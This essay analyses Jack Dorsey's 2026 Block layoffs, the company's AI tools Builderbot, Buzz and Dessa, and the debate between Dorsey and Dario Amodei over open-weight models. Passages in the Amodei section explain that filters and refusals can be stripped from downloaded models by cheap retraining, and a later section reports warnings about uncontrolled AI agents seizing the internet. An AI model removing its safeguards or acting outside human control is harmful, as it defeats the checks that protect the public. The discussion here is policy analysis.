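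Dorsey also published his note to staff under the username jack. He told them the company was not in trouble and he preferred one large cut to repeated rounds that would wear down morale. Laid-off employees in the United States would get 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, six months of health care and $5,000. He took responsibility for the decision and accepted that some choices might be wrong. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) noticed that Dorsey used capital letters when writing to shareholders but not to staff, and took this as a sign of whom he respected.

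Block's shares closed at $54.53 that day and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading, according to Kurtenbach (2026). This shows that investors liked the cut, but not that they believed the explanation. Block had just forecast that in 2026 gross profit would grow 18 percent and adjusted operating income would grow 54 percent, excluding restructuring and some other costs from the latter. Shareholders would welcome savings on that scale whether AI or ordinary overstaffing had made them possible.

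Dorsey described how he reached the number in a podcast interview that spring, Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*. In December 2025, he said, AI models went from being good at prototypes to understanding large, old bodies of code like Block's. His executives tried the new tools over the holidays. When they came back, he asked whether they would build the company the same way if they were starting now, and all of them said no. They then worked out the fewest people Block needed for three purposes:

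- keeping its services running
- complying with regulators and the law
- growing as it had promised investors, while rebuilding the company around AI

Block kept some spare capacity in case of mistakes, and Dorsey admitted it had made some. It took less than three weeks to go from first exploring the idea to carrying it out, which is very fast for a company that had paid regulators and customers large sums a year earlier over compliance and customer service failures. A coding model's progress in December is fairly weak evidence of how many people Block needs to investigate a stolen payment.

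### "From Hierarchy to Intelligence"

About five weeks after the cuts, Dorsey and Roelof Botha published an essay on what the smaller company was supposed to become. Botha was a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia and sat on the Block board that had approved the cuts, so the essay defends a plan both men were responsible for. Munis (2026) reported on it in early April in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*.

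Dorsey and Botha's *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* starts with the Roman army. One leader can manage only about three to eight people, so an army of thousands needs commanders of commanders. American railroads borrowed this arrangement from the military in the nineteenth century, and other companies copied the railroads. On this account, middle managers mainly carry information. They report what their teams are doing to those above them and bring decisions and priorities back down. If each manager oversees fewer people, the company needs more layers, and information takes longer to pass through them.

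Dorsey and Botha think AI can carry this information instead. Block's employees mostly work remotely, so their messages, documents, code and recorded meetings already exist as data. Software could use these records to build a constantly updated picture of the company, which the essay calls a "company world model". An engineer who wants to know whether another team has finished its part of a project would ask the software. A second model would describe customers, using Block's data on both sides of payments, from buyers on Cash App and sellers on Square.

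Another layer of AI would use both models to assemble services from parts Block already has, such as lending, payments and payroll. If it could not assemble what a customer needed, the missing part would go on the list of things to build, so product managers would no longer have to guess what belongs there.

Three roles would remain. Individual contributors build and run the systems. Directly responsible individuals each own a problem for a limited time and can draw on people from several teams. One might spend 90 days on why a certain group of sellers keeps leaving. Player-coaches develop other employees while still doing the work themselves. Dorsey said in the podcast that at most five layers separated him from any employee, and that he wanted two or three by the end of 2026. He said that ideally all 6,000 people would report to him.

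The essay calls such a company a "mini-AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Dorsey means something more modest, a company whose shared knowledge is held in an AI system that any employee can question and help steer. When the interviewer suggested that AI would make most of the decisions, Botha and Dorsey both disagreed. Dorsey said it would give people more context for their own decisions.

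One of the essay's examples, a restaurant heading into a slow season, shows the difference. In a conventional company, a product manager might notice from sales reports that many restaurants run short of cash in January. She proposes a seasonal loan to her director, who weighs it against other teams' proposals and takes it to a vice president. The lending, payments and Square teams each have to find time for it, and their managers meet to agree on dates. Months later the company launches one standard loan, and the restaurant's owner has to find it and apply.

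In Dorsey and Botha's version, software detects the pattern in this restaurant's payments. It puts together a short-term loan, fits the repayments to the expected dip and shows the owner the offer before she looks for one. No manager has to approve a new product. If Block had no way to pause repayments for a week when the restaurant is closed, its engineers would learn from the failed attempt what to build next.

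The second version is clearly faster, and the owner may well get a better loan. But somebody still has to decide how much Block should lend to restaurants in total, what to do when the forecast is wrong, and whether it is right to offer debt to a business that has not asked for it. The essay leaves ethical and high-stakes decisions to people but doesn't explain who settles their disagreements. Managers do that now, along with hiring, judging performance and taking the blame. The essay gives some of these duties to the new roles, so it keeps part of the management it abolishes.

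Earlier attempts to do without managers mostly failed. Dorsey and Botha mention Zappos, which lost many employees, and Valve, whose flat structure proved hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. They argue that those companies lacked technology to do the coordinating. Technology could plausibly take over status reports, but much less plausibly the settling of disputes. Dorsey called the predictive part of the plan "very much a research bet".

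The plan is also in some tension with his views on networks. He argues that no company should control public conversation, yet he wants a company where one system reads nearly everything employees write and everyone ideally answers to him. An employer is different from a public network, and Dorsey wants the whole staff to have access to the system. Even so, a company without middle managers loses people who can slow down or soften a chief executive's bad decisions.

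### Did AI cause the cuts?

Critics accused Dorsey of AI-washing, or presenting job cuts made for other reasons as the result of AI. They had good grounds for suspicion. Block's staff grew from 3,835 in 2019 to a peak of about 13,000 in 2023, according to Circlo. Late in 2023, Dorsey told employees that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", Fortune (2024) reported. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Less than three weeks before Block announced the cuts, Fortune (2026) reported that up to a tenth of the staff were already at risk of losing their jobs in annual performance reviews.

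Dorsey accepts part of this history. He said in the podcast that he had delegated too much and let Square and Cash App have separate chief executives, which he called "a mess". Companies run that way tend to hire two sets of people for similar work. But he maintains that the new tools changed how many people Block needed.

Dorsey's record gives him some support. When Block cut almost 1,000 roles in March 2025, he told staff that AI replacing workers was not the reason, according to Newser, although he could have used the same fashionable excuse then. That November, an executive told investors that automating the company was already the engineering team's top priority for 2025 (Block, 2025). Overstaffing probably explains why Block could cut so many people at once, and AI explains the timing and perhaps some of the scale. Nobody outside Block can say how many of the 4,000 job cuts were due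 to each.

Block has kept growing since then with far fewer people. In the third quarter of 2026, gross profit rose 22 percent from a year earlier to $3.24 billion, and adjusted operating income rose 92 percent to $923 million. Shaju and Srivastava (2026) reported in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* that the company also raised its forecast for the year. The next day, its shares rose 15.3 percent to $87.63, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026). That was about 60 percent above their price just before Dorsey announced the cuts.

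Lending did more for these profits than AI did. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's loans. Block's figures support this. Gross profit grew by about $580 million over the year and adjusted operating income by about $440 million, so the costs in between rose. The increase came from losses on loans and payments, which rose 65.6 percent to $602 million, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). Excluding those losses, costs fell by roughly $100 million, or about 6 percent, a surprisingly small saving for a company that had let go of around two-fifths of its staff. One good quarter also doesn't show that the loans are safe, because some borrowers may fail to repay later.

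### The forecast for other companies

Dorsey predicted that most companies would follow within a year, by February 2027. A few have made similar changes. In May 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut 14 percent of its staff and replaced managers with "player-coaches", according to Fortune. But the following month Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said there was "zero evidence" that AI was eliminating jobs, and argued that it was creating them.

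By early December 2026, cuts like Block's were still unusual. If "similar structural changes" means losing a large share of the staff, the forecast looked likely to fail. If the phrase means reorganizing work around AI, the forecast is too vague to check. Layoffs are also an incomplete measure, since a company can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Slok's remark is from June, and AI has improved considerably since then, so the remark does not rule out larger effects later.

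The economist Claudia Sahm objected that Block is not a typical company, and much in the essay supports her. Its plan depends on employees whose work already exists as data and on a detailed record of what customers do with their money. A hospital or a building firm has much less of either, and many of its staff do physical work that software alone cannot do. Dorsey and Botha also write that AI is "just a cost optimization story" for a company without some deep and growing understanding of its own, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast about most companies.

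### Builderbot, Buzz and Dessa

On June 17, 2026, Block described Builderbot, an internal system that coordinates several AI agents across all of Block's code. An employee tags it in Slack and describes a bug or a new feature. Builderbot finds the relevant code, writes a change, runs automated tests and revises its work, while colleagues follow along and correct it. It is built on goose, but Block has not released Builderbot itself to the public.

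Block (2026) reported that Builderbot completes about 1,500 code changes a week, or 15 percent of all changes to the software its customers use, which implies a total of about 10,000 a week. These counts measure activity better than value, since a one-line correction counts the same as a major feature. People and other tools make the remaining 85 percent of changes, although all of Block's engineers regularly use AI.

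Buzz, a workplace chat program in which people and AI agents share the same channels, followed on July 21. The Next Web's *Jack Dorsey’s Block takes on Slack with Buzz* (2026) presented it as a rival to Slack. An agent in Buzz can join a discussion, review code or run a task within the permissions its team has set. Because Buzz runs on Nostr, each agent has its own key, as a person does. A company can move its agents to another Nostr service without losing their identities or history, and colleagues can check which agent sent a message.

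Buzz is open source and publicly available. Companies can run it on their own servers or use a version that Block hosts, according to Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026). It works with agents built on any company's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that at launch Block had not finished the mobile apps or the approval gates, which make a workflow wait for permission. The missing gates matter more, because a company that lets agents act on its systems needs a reliable way to stop them before they act.

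In November Block began selling its internal AI tools to other businesses through Builderlab, a managed service based on Buzz, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). Dorsey said Block built the tools because it needed them, and opened them because the opportunity was much larger than Block. Charging for a managed version of free software is a common way to make money from open source. In August Dorsey had told analysts that the company was still experimenting with how to charge for AI, Payments Dive reported. Block expected its first direct revenue from AI tools in the last quarter of 2026.

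Block also unveiled Dessa, a speech model, at the end of October. Dessa is "duplex", meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, so customers can interrupt it as they would a person. In May, Dorsey had called voice "the definitive interface of the future", according to Payments Dive, and described people talking to Cash App about their money and asking it to build the features they want. Block has made the model public, but 商傳媒's account does not describe it as open-weight.

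## What Dorsey has said about AI

Dorsey argued for open AI well before Block had an AI agent to offer. At a JP Morgan technology conference in 2023, he said he was "so thrilled" about open-source models because companies like Block, whose main business is not building AI, could "compete on a level playing field". He had been watching LLaMA, a language model that Meta released to approved researchers in February 2023 and that someone leaked within weeks. Livewire Markets' *What We Can Learn About AI from Jack Dorsey* quotes him marveling at how quickly outside programmers had improved it. He somewhat overestimated the improved versions when he thought they had already passed OpenAI's GPT-3 and were approaching GPT-4. He also liked that Block could run the model on its own machines.

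Block had a commercial reason to want free AI models. In the same remarks, Dorsey said that "the true heart of what makes any AI model great is that data". Free models would give Block the part of AI it lacked without weakening its own advantage, its private payment data.

In June 2023 Dorsey disagreed with Elon Musk over AI regulation and praised Meta's open approach. Musk wanted a government regulator, and in March had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Meta was less open then than Dorsey's praise suggests. Most outsiders had LLaMA only because it had leaked, and Meta did not allow businesses to use any version until July.

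### What an open-weight model is

A language model is mainly a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to calculate the next word. Training sets these numbers, which determine almost everything about how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers. Customers send requests and get answers, and the developer can record or refuse requests, change the model, or close an account.

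The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, so anyone with enough computing power can run it, train it further on their own examples, and keep using the same version even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind.

Dorsey usually says "open source" for both open-source software and AI models with open weights, but open weights give people less. Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data, so nobody else can rebuild it from scratch. A programmer can also read source code and work out what it does, which is rarely possible with the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

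### Oslo, DeepSeek and the podcasts

Dorsey gave his fullest public warning about AI on June 5, 2024, at the Oslo Freedom Forum, an annual human rights conference. Most of the talk was about social media. He called the debate over free speech "a complete distraction" and said the real debate should be about free will. He said "we are being programmed" by recommendation algorithms, which learn what people like, show them more of it, and so gradually shape what they like next.

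He then extended the point to AI. "Five companies are building tools that we will all become entirely dependent upon," he said, adding that the tools are so complicated that nobody knows how to verify them. He did not name the companies, but Hetzner (2024), in *Twitter founder Jack Dorsey warns social media algorithms are draining people*, guessed that he meant Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic, and OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Dorsey also warned against depending on any one chief executive, and mentioned Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk. Musk, who by then had his own AI company, posted that Dorsey was right.

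Dorsey said in Oslo that publishing an algorithm's code would not solve the problem, because people still could not predict what it would show them and its owner could change it at any time. He wanted a marketplace of algorithms where people could switch between them whenever they liked or build their own, as he had already proposed for social media.

Dorsey's best-known statement on AI is "Open source everything," which he posted on X (formerly Twitter) on January 27, 2025. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that rivaled the leading American ones and had reportedly cost far less to develop. *Block launches open-source AI agent Goose* (Schwartz, 2025) presented the post as praise for DeepSeek's approach. The post was also well timed for Block, which released goose the next day.

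Dorsey then appeared on two podcasts in 2025. One was Revolution.Social, hosted by the programmer Evan Henshaw-Plath, known as Rabble. Henshaw-Plath had hired Dorsey at Odeo and belongs to the Nostr collective that Dorsey funded, according to *Jack Dorsey says the process of purchasing Twitter was a ‘disaster’*, so he was not a hostile interviewer. Revolution.Social lists "the problem with centralized AI firms" among the subjects they discussed.

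The other was Market Mondays, an investing show hosted by Rashad Bilal and Troy Millings, which posted a clip of its interview on October 14, 2025. According to the summary in Market Mondays' *Jack Dorsey Talks AI, Bitcoin & The Future of Decentralization* (2025), Dorsey warned that a few companies were gaining control of AI and could determine how millions of people experience truth, creativity and discovery. He wanted open-source models so that the technology would belong to everyone. The summary is in the show's words, and Dorsey's own may have been more careful.

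According to the same summary, Dorsey described the fear that AI will replace jobs as part of a "closed mindset" that holds people back. He advised people to try the tools and judge for themselves. Four months later, he announced Block's job cuts and gave AI as the reason.

### The argument for open AI

Dorsey has never set out his argument in one place. Put together from these statements, it has five premises:

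1. **A few companies control the strongest AI models.** Dorsey said this in Oslo.
2. **Whoever controls the models influences what people see and can do.** He said this directly about social media algorithms. About AI, he said that people would become dependent on it. The stronger claim about truth and discovery comes from the Market Mondays summary.
3. **Open models let other people run, change and inspect them.** Dorsey praised the first two in 2023. Block later made the claim about inspection.
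4. **This weakens the hold of the few companies.** Dorsey implies it, most clearly in his remark about a level playing field.
5. **The benefit outweighs any extra danger from misuse.** The argument needs this premise, but none of these statements defends it.

He concludes that AI should be open.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, partly because of what Dorsey said in Oslo. If people cannot predict a recommendation algorithm by reading its code, they will hardly do better with a language model's weights. Openness does help with inspection, because researchers can run many more experiments on a model they possess than on one they reach through a company's website. But it helps much more with his other complaint, that the owner can change the system at any time, because the owner cannot alter a copy that a user has already downloaded. Like his case for protocols, the argument is strongest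 as one about users being able to leave.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has disputed the fourth premise. Fortune (2026) reported that in a post on X on August 15, 2026, he said the choice between regulation that entrenches a few companies and wide distribution through open models is a false one, and that institutions such as courts can also spread power. In comments published three days later by Fortune (2026), he accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. He said open models only partly address this, since they need the computing power too.

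Amodei is right that someone has to pay to train an open-weight model, and the company that pays can stop publishing new ones. But running a finished model costs far less than training it, and users can rent the machines from many competing suppliers. A business that can switch suppliers and keep its model is in a stronger position than one whose only supplier owns the model. Open models therefore reduce the leading companies' power, though perhaps by less than Dorsey's slogan suggests.

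### The July 2026 letter

The argument became a matter of national policy in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using such models. The chipmaker Nvidia organized an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Microsoft and Meta signed it. OpenAI and Google joined days later, as Masnick recounted on Techdirt on July 29. That left Anthropic as the "most prominent holdout", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

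Block signed too, and explained why on July 31. Its statement speaks for the company and does not quote Dorsey. Block (2026) gave four main reasons for supporting open weights:

- They strengthen competition.
- They give more people access, because start-ups and researchers can build on good models without paying "per-task fees to a handful of providers".
- They can improve security, provided that someone pays for adequate auditing and maintenance.
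- They let organizations run and adapt AI themselves instead of giving up control to one supplier.

Block added that control over foundational technologies should be "broadly distributed rather than concentrated", which is close to what Dorsey has said for years. It also promised to engage constructively on "reasonable safeguards", but did not say what these were or whether a government should be able to stop the release of a model that lacked them. Even so, the mention of safeguards is a qualification that "Open source everything" does not include.

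### Amodei's objections

Amodei replied to the letter on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, help competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. His objections concerned powerful models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

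His first objection was that nobody can withdraw weights once they are released. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can change the model or take it offline that day, but it can't do this to copies of an open-weight model that are already on other people's computers. Meta, for example, had meant to choose who received LLaMA, which Dorsey had admired, and could not get it back after it leaked. The same permanence protects a business from a supplier that changes its terms, so the benefit and the danger are hard to separate.

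Amodei also objected that open-weight models are very difficult to guard or monitor. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters over questions and answers, and look for accounts that keep trying to get around these safeguards. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters, and the developer can't see their questions. Further training can also weaken or remove the model's refusals, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

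Finally, Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The claim has some force for software, where a program's owner can use AI to find flaws and quickly release a fix. Amodei thought biology could be much worse, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case. He did not say this was certain, and he wanted rigorous tests before release to settle such questions.

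He therefore proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with weaker ones exempt. He also wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. These last two proposals had less to do with openness than with his main worry, that an authoritarian government could overtake the United States.

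Masnick, whose essay had inspired Dorsey's plans for Bluesky, was unconvinced. He wrote in the headline of his Techdirt post that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that made open-weight models good. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is fair, because it has released no open-weight model and competes with companies that do. But Nvidia also gains when more companies run their own models, Block gains when it can pay less for AI, and the commercial interests on both sides don't settle whether the dangers are real.

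Amodei's objections expose the missing fifth premise. An argument about the concentration of power can show that open models have a large benefit, but not that the benefit is larger than the harm from a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Dorsey's and Block's case seems stronger for the great majority of models, which give no such help, and Amodei accepts much of it. They may disagree only about a small number of very capable models, but it is hard to tell because Block has not said which safeguards it considers reasonable.

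### September 2026

The debate was already shifting from how open AI should be to how fast it should develop. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support international tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Willison counted Amodei among the signatories. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued the same day that widely available "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments. Zuckerberg's argument was much closer to Dorsey's than the petition was.

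On September 12, Amodei went further and called on AI companies to "slow the pace" at which they improve their models, a phrase that the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quoted to attack. He warned that large groups of AI agents outside anyone's control might seize the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Altman and Musk had both backed him by the next day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026).

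The cryptocurrency and technology news site Decrypt summarized Dorsey's position that month as support for independent testing and narrowly justified restrictions. It is unclear from this paraphrase whether he wants testing to be voluntary or compulsory, or whether he would let a government block a model that failed.

If the summary is accurate, Dorsey had changed his position somewhat since 2023, when he disagreed with Musk over regulation. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since a person can oppose a general regulator and still accept a rule against a specific, proven danger. His new position would be fairly close to Amodei's July proposal on testing, but it would not amount to support for a slowdown, which would hold back even models that had not failed a test.

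Dorsey has made no known public statement about whether people could lose control of advanced AI, or about alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The closest is his remark in Oslo that nobody can verify what these tools are doing, but he was concerned there about dependence on the companies that make them. Amodei's September warning was about AI agents that no company controls. Giving more people their own copy of a model would not prevent such agents and could make them harder to stop. Dorsey's best reply would be that open weights let more researchers look for the problem, but he has not made that argument.

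Block was more cautious with its own speech model, Dessa, than Dorsey's slogan suggests. When Dorsey announced the model on October 23, 2026, Block gave early access only to a limited group of AI safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers*. Block said it was interested in signs of distress or pain that a voice conveys but a transcript can lose. Dorsey praised the demonstrations as "full of emotion, nuance, pauses, and a natural cadence". Block did not publish the model's size, the amount of training data or any test results at that stage.

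Such a model warrants caution. Block says Dessa can run on a high-end laptop, so if it published the weights, it could not monitor what people did with them. EconoTimes mentions a 2024 University of Illinois study in which AI voice agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 36 percent of simulated scams. The study did not involve Dessa or test whether the agents could persuade real victims. But criminals posing as Cash App staff had already tricked Block's customers over the phone, and a free model that sounds convincingly human could make that fraud cheaper.
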